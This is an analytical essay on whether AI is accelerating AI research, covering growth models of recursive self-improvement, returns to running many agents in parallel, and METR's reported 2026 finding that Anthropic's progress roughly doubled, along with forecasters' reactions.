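AI strengthens the loop only if it speeds up research, which is harder to measure than agent activity. OpenAI's use of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, rose 124-fold per researcher, but each researcher ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. If experiments depended on tokens alone, their number would have grown as roughly the tenth root of token use (124^0.1 ≈ 1.6), and doubling it would take about a thousand times as many tokens.

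Even the rise to 1.6 may not be entirely due to the agents. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI's researchers also had much more computing power, which makes it hard to isolate the agents' contribution. On the other hand, a count of experiments doesn't show whether agents help people choose better ones, and many tokens go into work not meant to produce an experiment.

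OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months. In separate questions, the median answers were 40% of their team's headcount and 30% of its computing power. If 60 people with agents can do as much as 100 without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The choice was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that people who use agents every day see them as a substantial help, not a replacement for the team.

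### When the loop sustains itself

A feedback loop sustains itself only if a given gain in capability speeds up research by more than it makes the next equal gain harder. Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote Forethought's August study, discusses a standard economic model that makes this exact. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, L the amount of research labour and δ a constant. Then the growth rate of A is

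g = δL^λ / A^β

Here β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, as it did for economic growth as a whole. The new constant, λ, accounts for duplicated effort. It is at most 1, and if it is below 1, twice as many researchers working at the same time produce less than twice as much progress.

Suppose AI systems do all the research with computing power C. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so L = CA and

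g = δC^λ A^(λ − β)

Each doubling of A now makes research 2^λ times as fast and the next doubling 2^β times as hard. If C stays fixed, progress accelerates when λ is greater than β, stays exponential when they are equal and slows down when λ is smaller. Full automation therefore does not guarantee an explosion, which is Naam's second claim.

For illustration, suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes a year and each doubling makes the next one 1.6 times as hard.

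| Each doubling speeds up research | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 12 months | 17 months | 25 months | 37 months |
| 1.6 times | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 times | 12 months | 9.6 months | 7.7 months | 6.1 months |

In the last row, infinitely many doublings would fit into five years. If strength is measured by the ratio λ/β, the loop in the first row is about five times too weak to sustain itself (log 1.1 / log 1.6 ≈ 0.2). The example illustrates the scale of Naam's estimate but does not reproduce his calculation.

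A weak loop still makes progress faster when people keep adding computers and researchers from outside. If these inputs grow at a steady rate and the loop has a fraction s of the strength it needs to sustain itself, the long-run rate of progress is

1 / (1 − s)

times what it would be without the feedback. A loop ten times too weak adds 11% to the rate, and one five times too weak adds 25%. At half the required strength, progress doubles in speed, and at nine-tenths it becomes ten times as fast. A lasting acceleration caused by AI, such as the one METR reported at Anthropic in November, would therefore be evidence that Naam's estimate is too low.

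The steady rise in the ECI is weaker evidence than it looks, because AI may be making up for ideas getting harder to find. Anthropic has reported that more powerful AI was key to maintaining the current pace of progress, which Naam repeats in his October essay. If so, the ECI would have risen more slowly without AI's help.

### Estimates of the loop's strength

Naam calls his figure of five to ten a tentative calibration and expects to update it. Even economists who model the loop in detail are very uncertain about its strength. Two METR researchers wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* with seven other economists and describe its conclusions in a note for METR. They break the feedback into separate links and find that the most uncertain is how much more capable AI speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. Any single figure for the loop's strength has to assume a value for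 this link. The two researchers call their own calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

They also discuss why an acceleration might fizzle out. AI developers could run short of data, experiments, or computing power for training and running models. AI systems might also become good at improving algorithms, or at research and development more broadly, without becoming more capable in general. But the researchers do not find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

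Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reached a much less favourable result for Naam in their 2025 study, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*. They compared how fast AI software has improved with how fast the number of researchers in the field has grown. In the model above, when human researchers make steady progress, λ times the growth rate of the workforce equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. So if software improves faster than the workforce grows, λ is greater than β. Eth and Davidson find that software probably does improve faster, so progress could accelerate once AI systems do the research.

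Their method attributes all past progress to people. But researchers also had increasing computing power for their experiments, and if some of the progress came from that, λ/β is lower than it appears. A growing workforce of AI researchers running on a fixed stock of chips would not have this increase in computing power. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Noahpinion summarises, find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely but still possible, since β can be above zero and still be smaller than λ.

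### The time needed for each generation

The formula also assumes that every improvement feeds back into research immediately. But a person or AI system has to design, train and test a new model before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and shows that it determines which kinds of growth are possible.

Capability can follow the vertical curve, reaching infinity at a finite date, only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If the generation time is fixed, this can't happen, however large the gains are. A new model every three months, each ten times as capable as the last, would multiply capability by 10,000 a year, which is exponential growth. If the generation time keeps halving, capability becomes infinite at a finite date even if each generation adds only one unit.

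Ord's main example of growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite is a quantity A that grows at the rate A log A. He thinks this could happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each contributed in proportion to the logarithm of that number. He considers the case fairly narrow if generations take no time, but much more likely if they take some time.

No generation can take zero time, so Ord expects any period of faster-than-exponential growth to end when AI developers can't shorten the loop further. This supports Naam's doubts about an unlimited runaway. It is less reassuring about a limited one, because a 10,000-fold gain in a year would overwhelm most institutions even if the growth were only exponential.

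### Millions of agents

Ord points out that a model in which A measures efficiency describes an explosion of labour, with ever more AI researchers of the same ability. He considers this model a lower bound, because the researchers could also make themselves more intelligent. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, an October sequel on Noahpinion, Naam asks how much the extra researchers would achieve. He considers only software, not the separate feedback from better chips and higher investment.

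He argues that agents working in parallel can solve many problems faster but help less with harder ones. Others assume much larger benefits from parallel work. In Eth and Davidson's illustration, twice as many researchers write twice as many papers. In a 2026 paper, Alan Chan and colleagues, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, assumed that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. That corresponds to a λ of about 1.4, so researchers would make one another more productive instead of duplicating work.

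Returns can diminish at different rates, and the differences become enormous at a large scale. If output grows with the square root of the number of agents, doubling it takes four times as many agents. With an exponent of 0.2 it takes 32 times as many, and with an exponent of 0.1 it takes 1,024 times as many. With logarithmic returns, each doubling of the number of agents adds the same amount of output. Naam writes that the clearest evidence from larger teams suggests logarithmic returns or worse, and that in some experiments the gains may stop altogether.

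Logarithmic returns to adding AI agents would be too weak for a runaway. Suppose each doubling of the number of agents adds 1 unit of research output. A million agents is about 20 doublings from a single agent, so they produce about 20 units, and two million produce 21, or 5% more. If the next doubling of software efficiency takes 20% more research than the last, the larger team will need longer to achieve it. The gap between output and the research needed then widens, because each further doubling of the team raises output by a smaller percentage.

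The Navier–Stokes proof seems to count against this. OpenAI ran around 10,000 agents at once for 88 hours, or about 100 years of continuous work, and they solved a problem that mathematicians had been unable to solve. Naam answers that the number of agents shows how much OpenAI put in but not how much the additional agents contributed. If 1,000 agents could have found the proof in a week or two, most of the extra agents just made the work faster. Nobody has published a comparison with a smaller number of agents.

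Naam's own evidence has gaps too. He compares the experimental results with the models' assumptions for 100 agents and then extends the curves to a billion, ten million times as many. He would like more data and expects to recalibrate. The experiments also tested today's agents, and agents may get better at working together. And much AI research consists of separate experiments, which agents with enough computing power can divide among themselves more easily than a single hard problem.

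Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* makes a similar case from the practice of building models. It predicts that AI will become central to that work, but that adding computing power and agents will bring more loss and repetition. It draws on the "complexity brake" of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. Good's argument doesn't include this effect, and Naam's disagreement with it is about how strong the effect is.

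### Whether AI research resembles mathematics

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, thinks the brake will not last long. In passages that Noahpinion quotes, he recalls that in 2023 a model could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and that three years later AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. He argues that AI systems have gone from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years in every field where people can check the answers and give the systems thousands of rounds of practice. He expects the same in AI research because, like mathematics, it rewards persistence and connecting ideas from neighbouring fields, and many of its results are easy to verify.

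Patel's argument weakens the inference that AI is far from replacing researchers because a model completes only a third of day-long tasks. Mathematicians could have dismissed the models of 2023 for similar reasons. He expects algorithms to improve radically faster once AI matches the best human researchers. AI systems already work at about ten times human speed and need no nights or weekends off, so each would do roughly 50 times as much work a week as a person. The estimate is reasonable as a measure of working time, since 168 hours at ten times human speed equal 42 working weeks of 40 hours.

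The comparison with mathematics is strongest for work that can be tested quickly and with little computing power, such as making a piece of code run faster. Testing a new training method usually means training a model with it, which takes time and computing power, and a method that helps a small model may fail on a large one. More's 1998 objection also applies, since an AI that thinks 50 times as fast still has to wait for the results.

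Patel also expects automated engineers to build tens of thousands of times as many training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks. This is currently among the agents' weakest skills. They completed only 29% of tasks that involved building environments for training or evaluation, according to OpenAI's November update, as reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. The low rate is evidence that an explosion has not already begun, but it may rise, since success rates on long tasks more than doubled in seven months.

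Even rapid progress in checkable work might not spread to everything else. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that AI can produce its own training data for mathematics and code by generating many problems and keeping those whose answers check out. Other fields depend more on data from people or real-world use, so models will probably need new methods that let them learn from far fewer examples. This agrees with Naam's distinction between narrow and broad superintelligence. But if AI systems automate the checkable parts of AI research first, they could then look for those methods themselves, and finding one may be the kind of conceptual breakthrough that Naam thinks a runaway requires.

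## METR's November 2026 finding of faster progress at Anthropic

When Naam wrote in late September that he saw no acceleration, he was working mainly from released models and figures that AI companies had chosen to publish. METR's staff were then about halfway through eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data. On 5 November they reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and the company's own use of AI was probably the main reason. The evidence for the faster pace is fairly good, but its cause is much less certain, and a single year can't show whether the pace will keep rising.

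### What METR saw

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, headcounts, spending on AI agents and staff surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR acknowledged that the public would therefore have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

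Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, and that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. His agreement lends the conclusions some support because he has seen the missing evidence, but Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and had reasons to want to look fast. METR takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it access to their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

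METR's main published result is that scores on the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic thus made about as much progress in one year as in the previous two. Anthropic calculates the scores itself and can include models that nobody outside the company has used. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) puts the new trend at about 29 points a year, so the old one must have been about 15.

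METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, with other sets of benchmarks and with some models left out. The podcast host Luisa Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement) that almost every version still gave a figure of around two. These checks make it unlikely that the result comes from one odd model or one choice of formula. They cannot correct for anything that affects all the scores, such as Anthropic training its models more heavily on the kinds of task in the AECI.

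METR thinks the estimate could be off by more than the confidence interval suggests. It would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3, and its staff disagreed among themselves. They had initially expected no large acceleration, because improvements get harder to find and progress depends heavily on computing power.

The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, such as coding problems whose answers a program can check. Progress on less clearly defined work could be slower. It could also be faster than the scores suggest, since AI's mathematics scores have not begun rising much faster even though AI systems have begun to solve famous open problems. The AECI also does not measure adoption or economic output, so a doubling of its growth rate does not test More's brakes or Caplan's bets on world output.

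### Ruling out computing power

More computing power was the obvious alternative explanation. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes a model's capability as the product of the computing power used to train it and the efficiency of the algorithms. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study. If training compute grows by the same percentage every year, it adds about the same amount of progress every year. Anthropic's growing supply of chips can therefore explain steady improvement in its models, but it could explain faster improvement only if the supply's growth rate had also risen.

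METR had figures for the computing power that Anthropic used in different areas of training, and it was confident that their growth had not sped up. This rules out faster growth in only one input. Tom Davidson (2026) points out in *Updates from METR report* that hiring or computing power for experiments could have grown faster. METR had data on headcount, and according to Rodriguez, it thought that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted so long.

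Training compute that grows steadily overall can still make the line look steeper if the growth comes in large steps. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Toby Ord allowed for this jump and found that Anthropic was progressing only about 1.4 times as fast as before. In a similar analysis, dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits the published points well.

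Ord's reading of the scores is reasonable. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the scores were only the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic had not redacted, and not the main reason for its conclusion. Rodriguez also reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli tested the finding on public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, and became convinced. Even the lower figures imply faster progress, so the dispute is mostly about how much faster.

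### The guess that AI caused 80% of it

METR guessed that AI was responsible for "perhaps" 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would have reached only 1.2 times the old pace without AI. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, but three kinds of evidence remain: timing, staff experience, and early signs that AI can do some research by itself.

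The pace began to increase around October 2025, when Claude became able to code for hours at a time. This timing fits METR's explanation, though not perfectly. Claude led almost none of Anthropic's research work in early 2026 and about a quarter of it by August, always under human supervision. If AI were the main cause, one might expect the trend line to have steepened sharply during those months, but METR's main estimate compares only one rate before October 2025 with one rate after it. Perhaps the remaining ideas became harder to find as AI became more helpful, and the two effects partly cancelled out. METR thinks that other causes played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share grew later.

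AI contributed mostly by helping people. According to McCandlish's summary, METR concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. One researcher said promising directions were found because people could give Claude ten ideas and see which ones worked. That would speed up research considerably, but researchers would still come up with the ideas.

Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A few months earlier, they had given a figure half as large for Claude Mythos 5. These numbers come from interviews and informal polls on Slack. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had found a staff survey to be weak evidence because of its small sample, its framing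 and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. OpenAI researchers' answers implied a gain of only about 1.7 times. The models and questions were different, but the sevenfold gap shows that such figures are unreliable.

Cotra nonetheless finds 12 plausible, because a large gain in researchers' productivity produces a much smaller gain in overall progress. Her calculation has three steps:

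1. Training compute did not speed up, so algorithms must have made up the whole difference. If algorithms used to provide half of all progress, they have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. If they provided two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3.
2. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the required speed-up, or by 4 to 9 times.
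3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the necessary gain in labour is higher still, perhaps 10 times.

The match with 12 is less impressive than it looks, because the answer depends heavily on the second step. If labour counted for a third of research effort instead of half, making algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast would take about 16 times as much labour (2.5³), even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Still, the calculation shows that AI would need to have had a very large effect to double progress, which is a reason to examine other causes closely.

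The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), proposes an explanation for the faster progress. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which it had trained by large-scale reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. Coding agents were then too weak to have caused this. Anthropic's scores show a similar change in late 2025 but none in 2024. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later.

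This weakens the argument from persistence, because OpenAI's faster trend also lasted, without much help from AI in research. A lasting increase therefore does not by itself point to AI as the cause. METR accepts part of nostalgebraist's explanation, since it lists an unusually slow start between 2023 and 2025 among the reasons it may have overestimated the acceleration. But METR also had internal records of progress in reinforcement learning, and Rodriguez reports that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. Outsiders cannot tell whether those records rule out nostalgebraist's explanation.

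METR therefore had more direct evidence for the size of the speed-up than for its cause. It measured the speed-up by comparing two sets of scores, but explaining it required an estimate of how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI, and no similar company worked without AI that year to provide a comparison.

### Why public models can show a steadier trend

METR's finding and Epoch AI's steady trend for the best models of all companies can both be right, though they seem to conflict, because the leading score depends on whichever company is ahead. If the leader gains 14 points a year and a company seven points behind speeds up to 29, the second company needs almost six months to catch up. Until then, the leading score keeps rising at 14 points a year. Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when measured against other companies' models than against its own past. METR suggests that Anthropic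 may have been catching up, or that its rivals had tuned their models more closely to the tests.

Delays between training and release can also hide an acceleration. Anthropic finished training three of the models in METR's study, Models 2, 3 and 4, between July and October. Suppose internal scores rose by 15 points a year until October 2025 and by 29 a year from then on. If Anthropic released models three months after training, public scores would rise by about 26 points in the year to October 2026. If the delay grew from three months to six during that year, public scores would rise by only about 18 points. The delays in adoption that Max More describes can hide an acceleration in the same way.

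The unreleased models are not all independent evidence. dprkay notes that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, which is about three weeks of progress at the new pace. He infers that each pair is two versions of the same underlying model. Much of the case for a continuing acceleration therefore depends on a few very recent scores.

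Naam was right that the public frontier showed no new bend, and METR's study does not contradict the OpenAI figures he used. But a steady frontier does not rule out an acceleration inside one company. He could have seen a sign of it even without internal data, since nostalgebraist plots Anthropic's models separately on the ordinary ECI and finds the late-2025 change there.

The finding also bears on Naam's estimate that the loop has only a tenth to a fifth of the strength it needs to sustain itself. Applying the earlier formula for a weak loop, 1/(1 − s), to METR's figures gives rough values for the loop's strength, s.

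| Pace compared with the old one | Share of the increase due to AI | AI multiplies the pace by | Strength of the loop (1 = self-sustaining) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 80% | 1.23 | 0.18 |
| 1.4 | 80% | 1.30 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.33 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 80% | 1.67 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 80% | 2.14 | 0.53 |

Only the lowest pace in METR's range fits Naam's estimate. With METR's central figures, the loop is two to four times as strong as he thought, but still less than half as strong as it would have to be. The formula describes a pace that has settled, and one year may be too short for that to happen. The loop could also get stronger as AI takes over more of the research.

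### A faster pace and an accelerating one

If AECI points work like ECI points, a steeper straight line means that the length of the tasks that models can complete still grows exponentially but doubles more often. In an intelligence explosion, the line would have to keep getting steeper. Rodriguez describes how this might look, with two years of progress at the old pace taking one year, then six months, then three months, then six weeks.

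| Gain worth two years at the old pace | Speed doubles once | Speed keeps doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 12 months | 6 months |
| 3rd | 12 months | 3 months |
| 4th | 12 months | 1.5 months |

If the second pattern continued, infinitely many such gains would fit into two years. By October 2026 Anthropic had completed only the first row, where the two patterns are the same. METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, and it could not rule out much faster progress within six months. But the published interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to show whether the pace was already increasing within the year.

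The speed-up could also fade. If AI made every researcher ten times as productive and then stopped improving, progress would jump, then slow towards its old rate as the remaining ideas became harder to find. Cotra points out that AI's contribution has to keep growing to maintain the faster pace. If the doubled pace lasted several more years, that would therefore be evidence that the loop was working, even if no explosion followed.

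Davidson divides the loop into three links: better models provide more research labour, more labour produces more effective research, and more research produces better models. In light of METR's study, he thinks the first link is much stronger than he previously thought. He is only slightly more confident in the second, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still limit what the extra labour achieves. He considers the third a bit stronger, since some of the progress in late 2025 seems to have come more easily than expected.

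His caution about the second link matters most for whether progress will keep accelerating or just stay faster. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, so extra labour evidently helps. This is evidence against an extreme bottleneck, but a moderate one could still take effect at several times today's pace. Some new algorithms may also work only in larger training runs, in which case progress would have to wait for more chips. A limit of five times the old pace would rule out runaway acceleration, but each year at that limit would still bring as much progress as five years did before.

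METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power over the next 12 months. It was not confident, because its view had changed several times as it received more information, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks. Davidson concludes that the evidence makes accelerating progress more likely but that it "could still go either way".

### Forecasts after the study

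Others changed their forecasts much more. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has moved his median date for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. He and his colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 if nobody deliberately slows development. They estimate that AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of their original scenario. Shlegeris sees about a one in three chance that AI companies will build superintelligence within a year. Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, says he had expected much less acceleration in 2026.

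Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR's study leaves open whether it will compound. These forecasts draw heavily on that same study, so their agreement adds little evidence. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a survey of the reactions, takes a rapid takeoff in 2027 seriously but warns against treating it as the expected outcome. It puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year at somewhat below 50%.

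Anthropic's safety policy has a related threshold, which the company crosses when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In August Anthropic reported a speed-up of less than two, but METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private numbers, with an interval too wide to distinguish this from two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

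In early November, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic says in a later filing that it has crossed the threshold, based on its current pace and its expectations for its next models. The threshold is a speed, so Anthropic could keep improving at that speed for years after crossing it. On the day METR published, McCandlish promised Anthropic's own analysis of its pace within weeks, along with new safety and security measures. In the later filing, the company says only that it is evaluating the implications.
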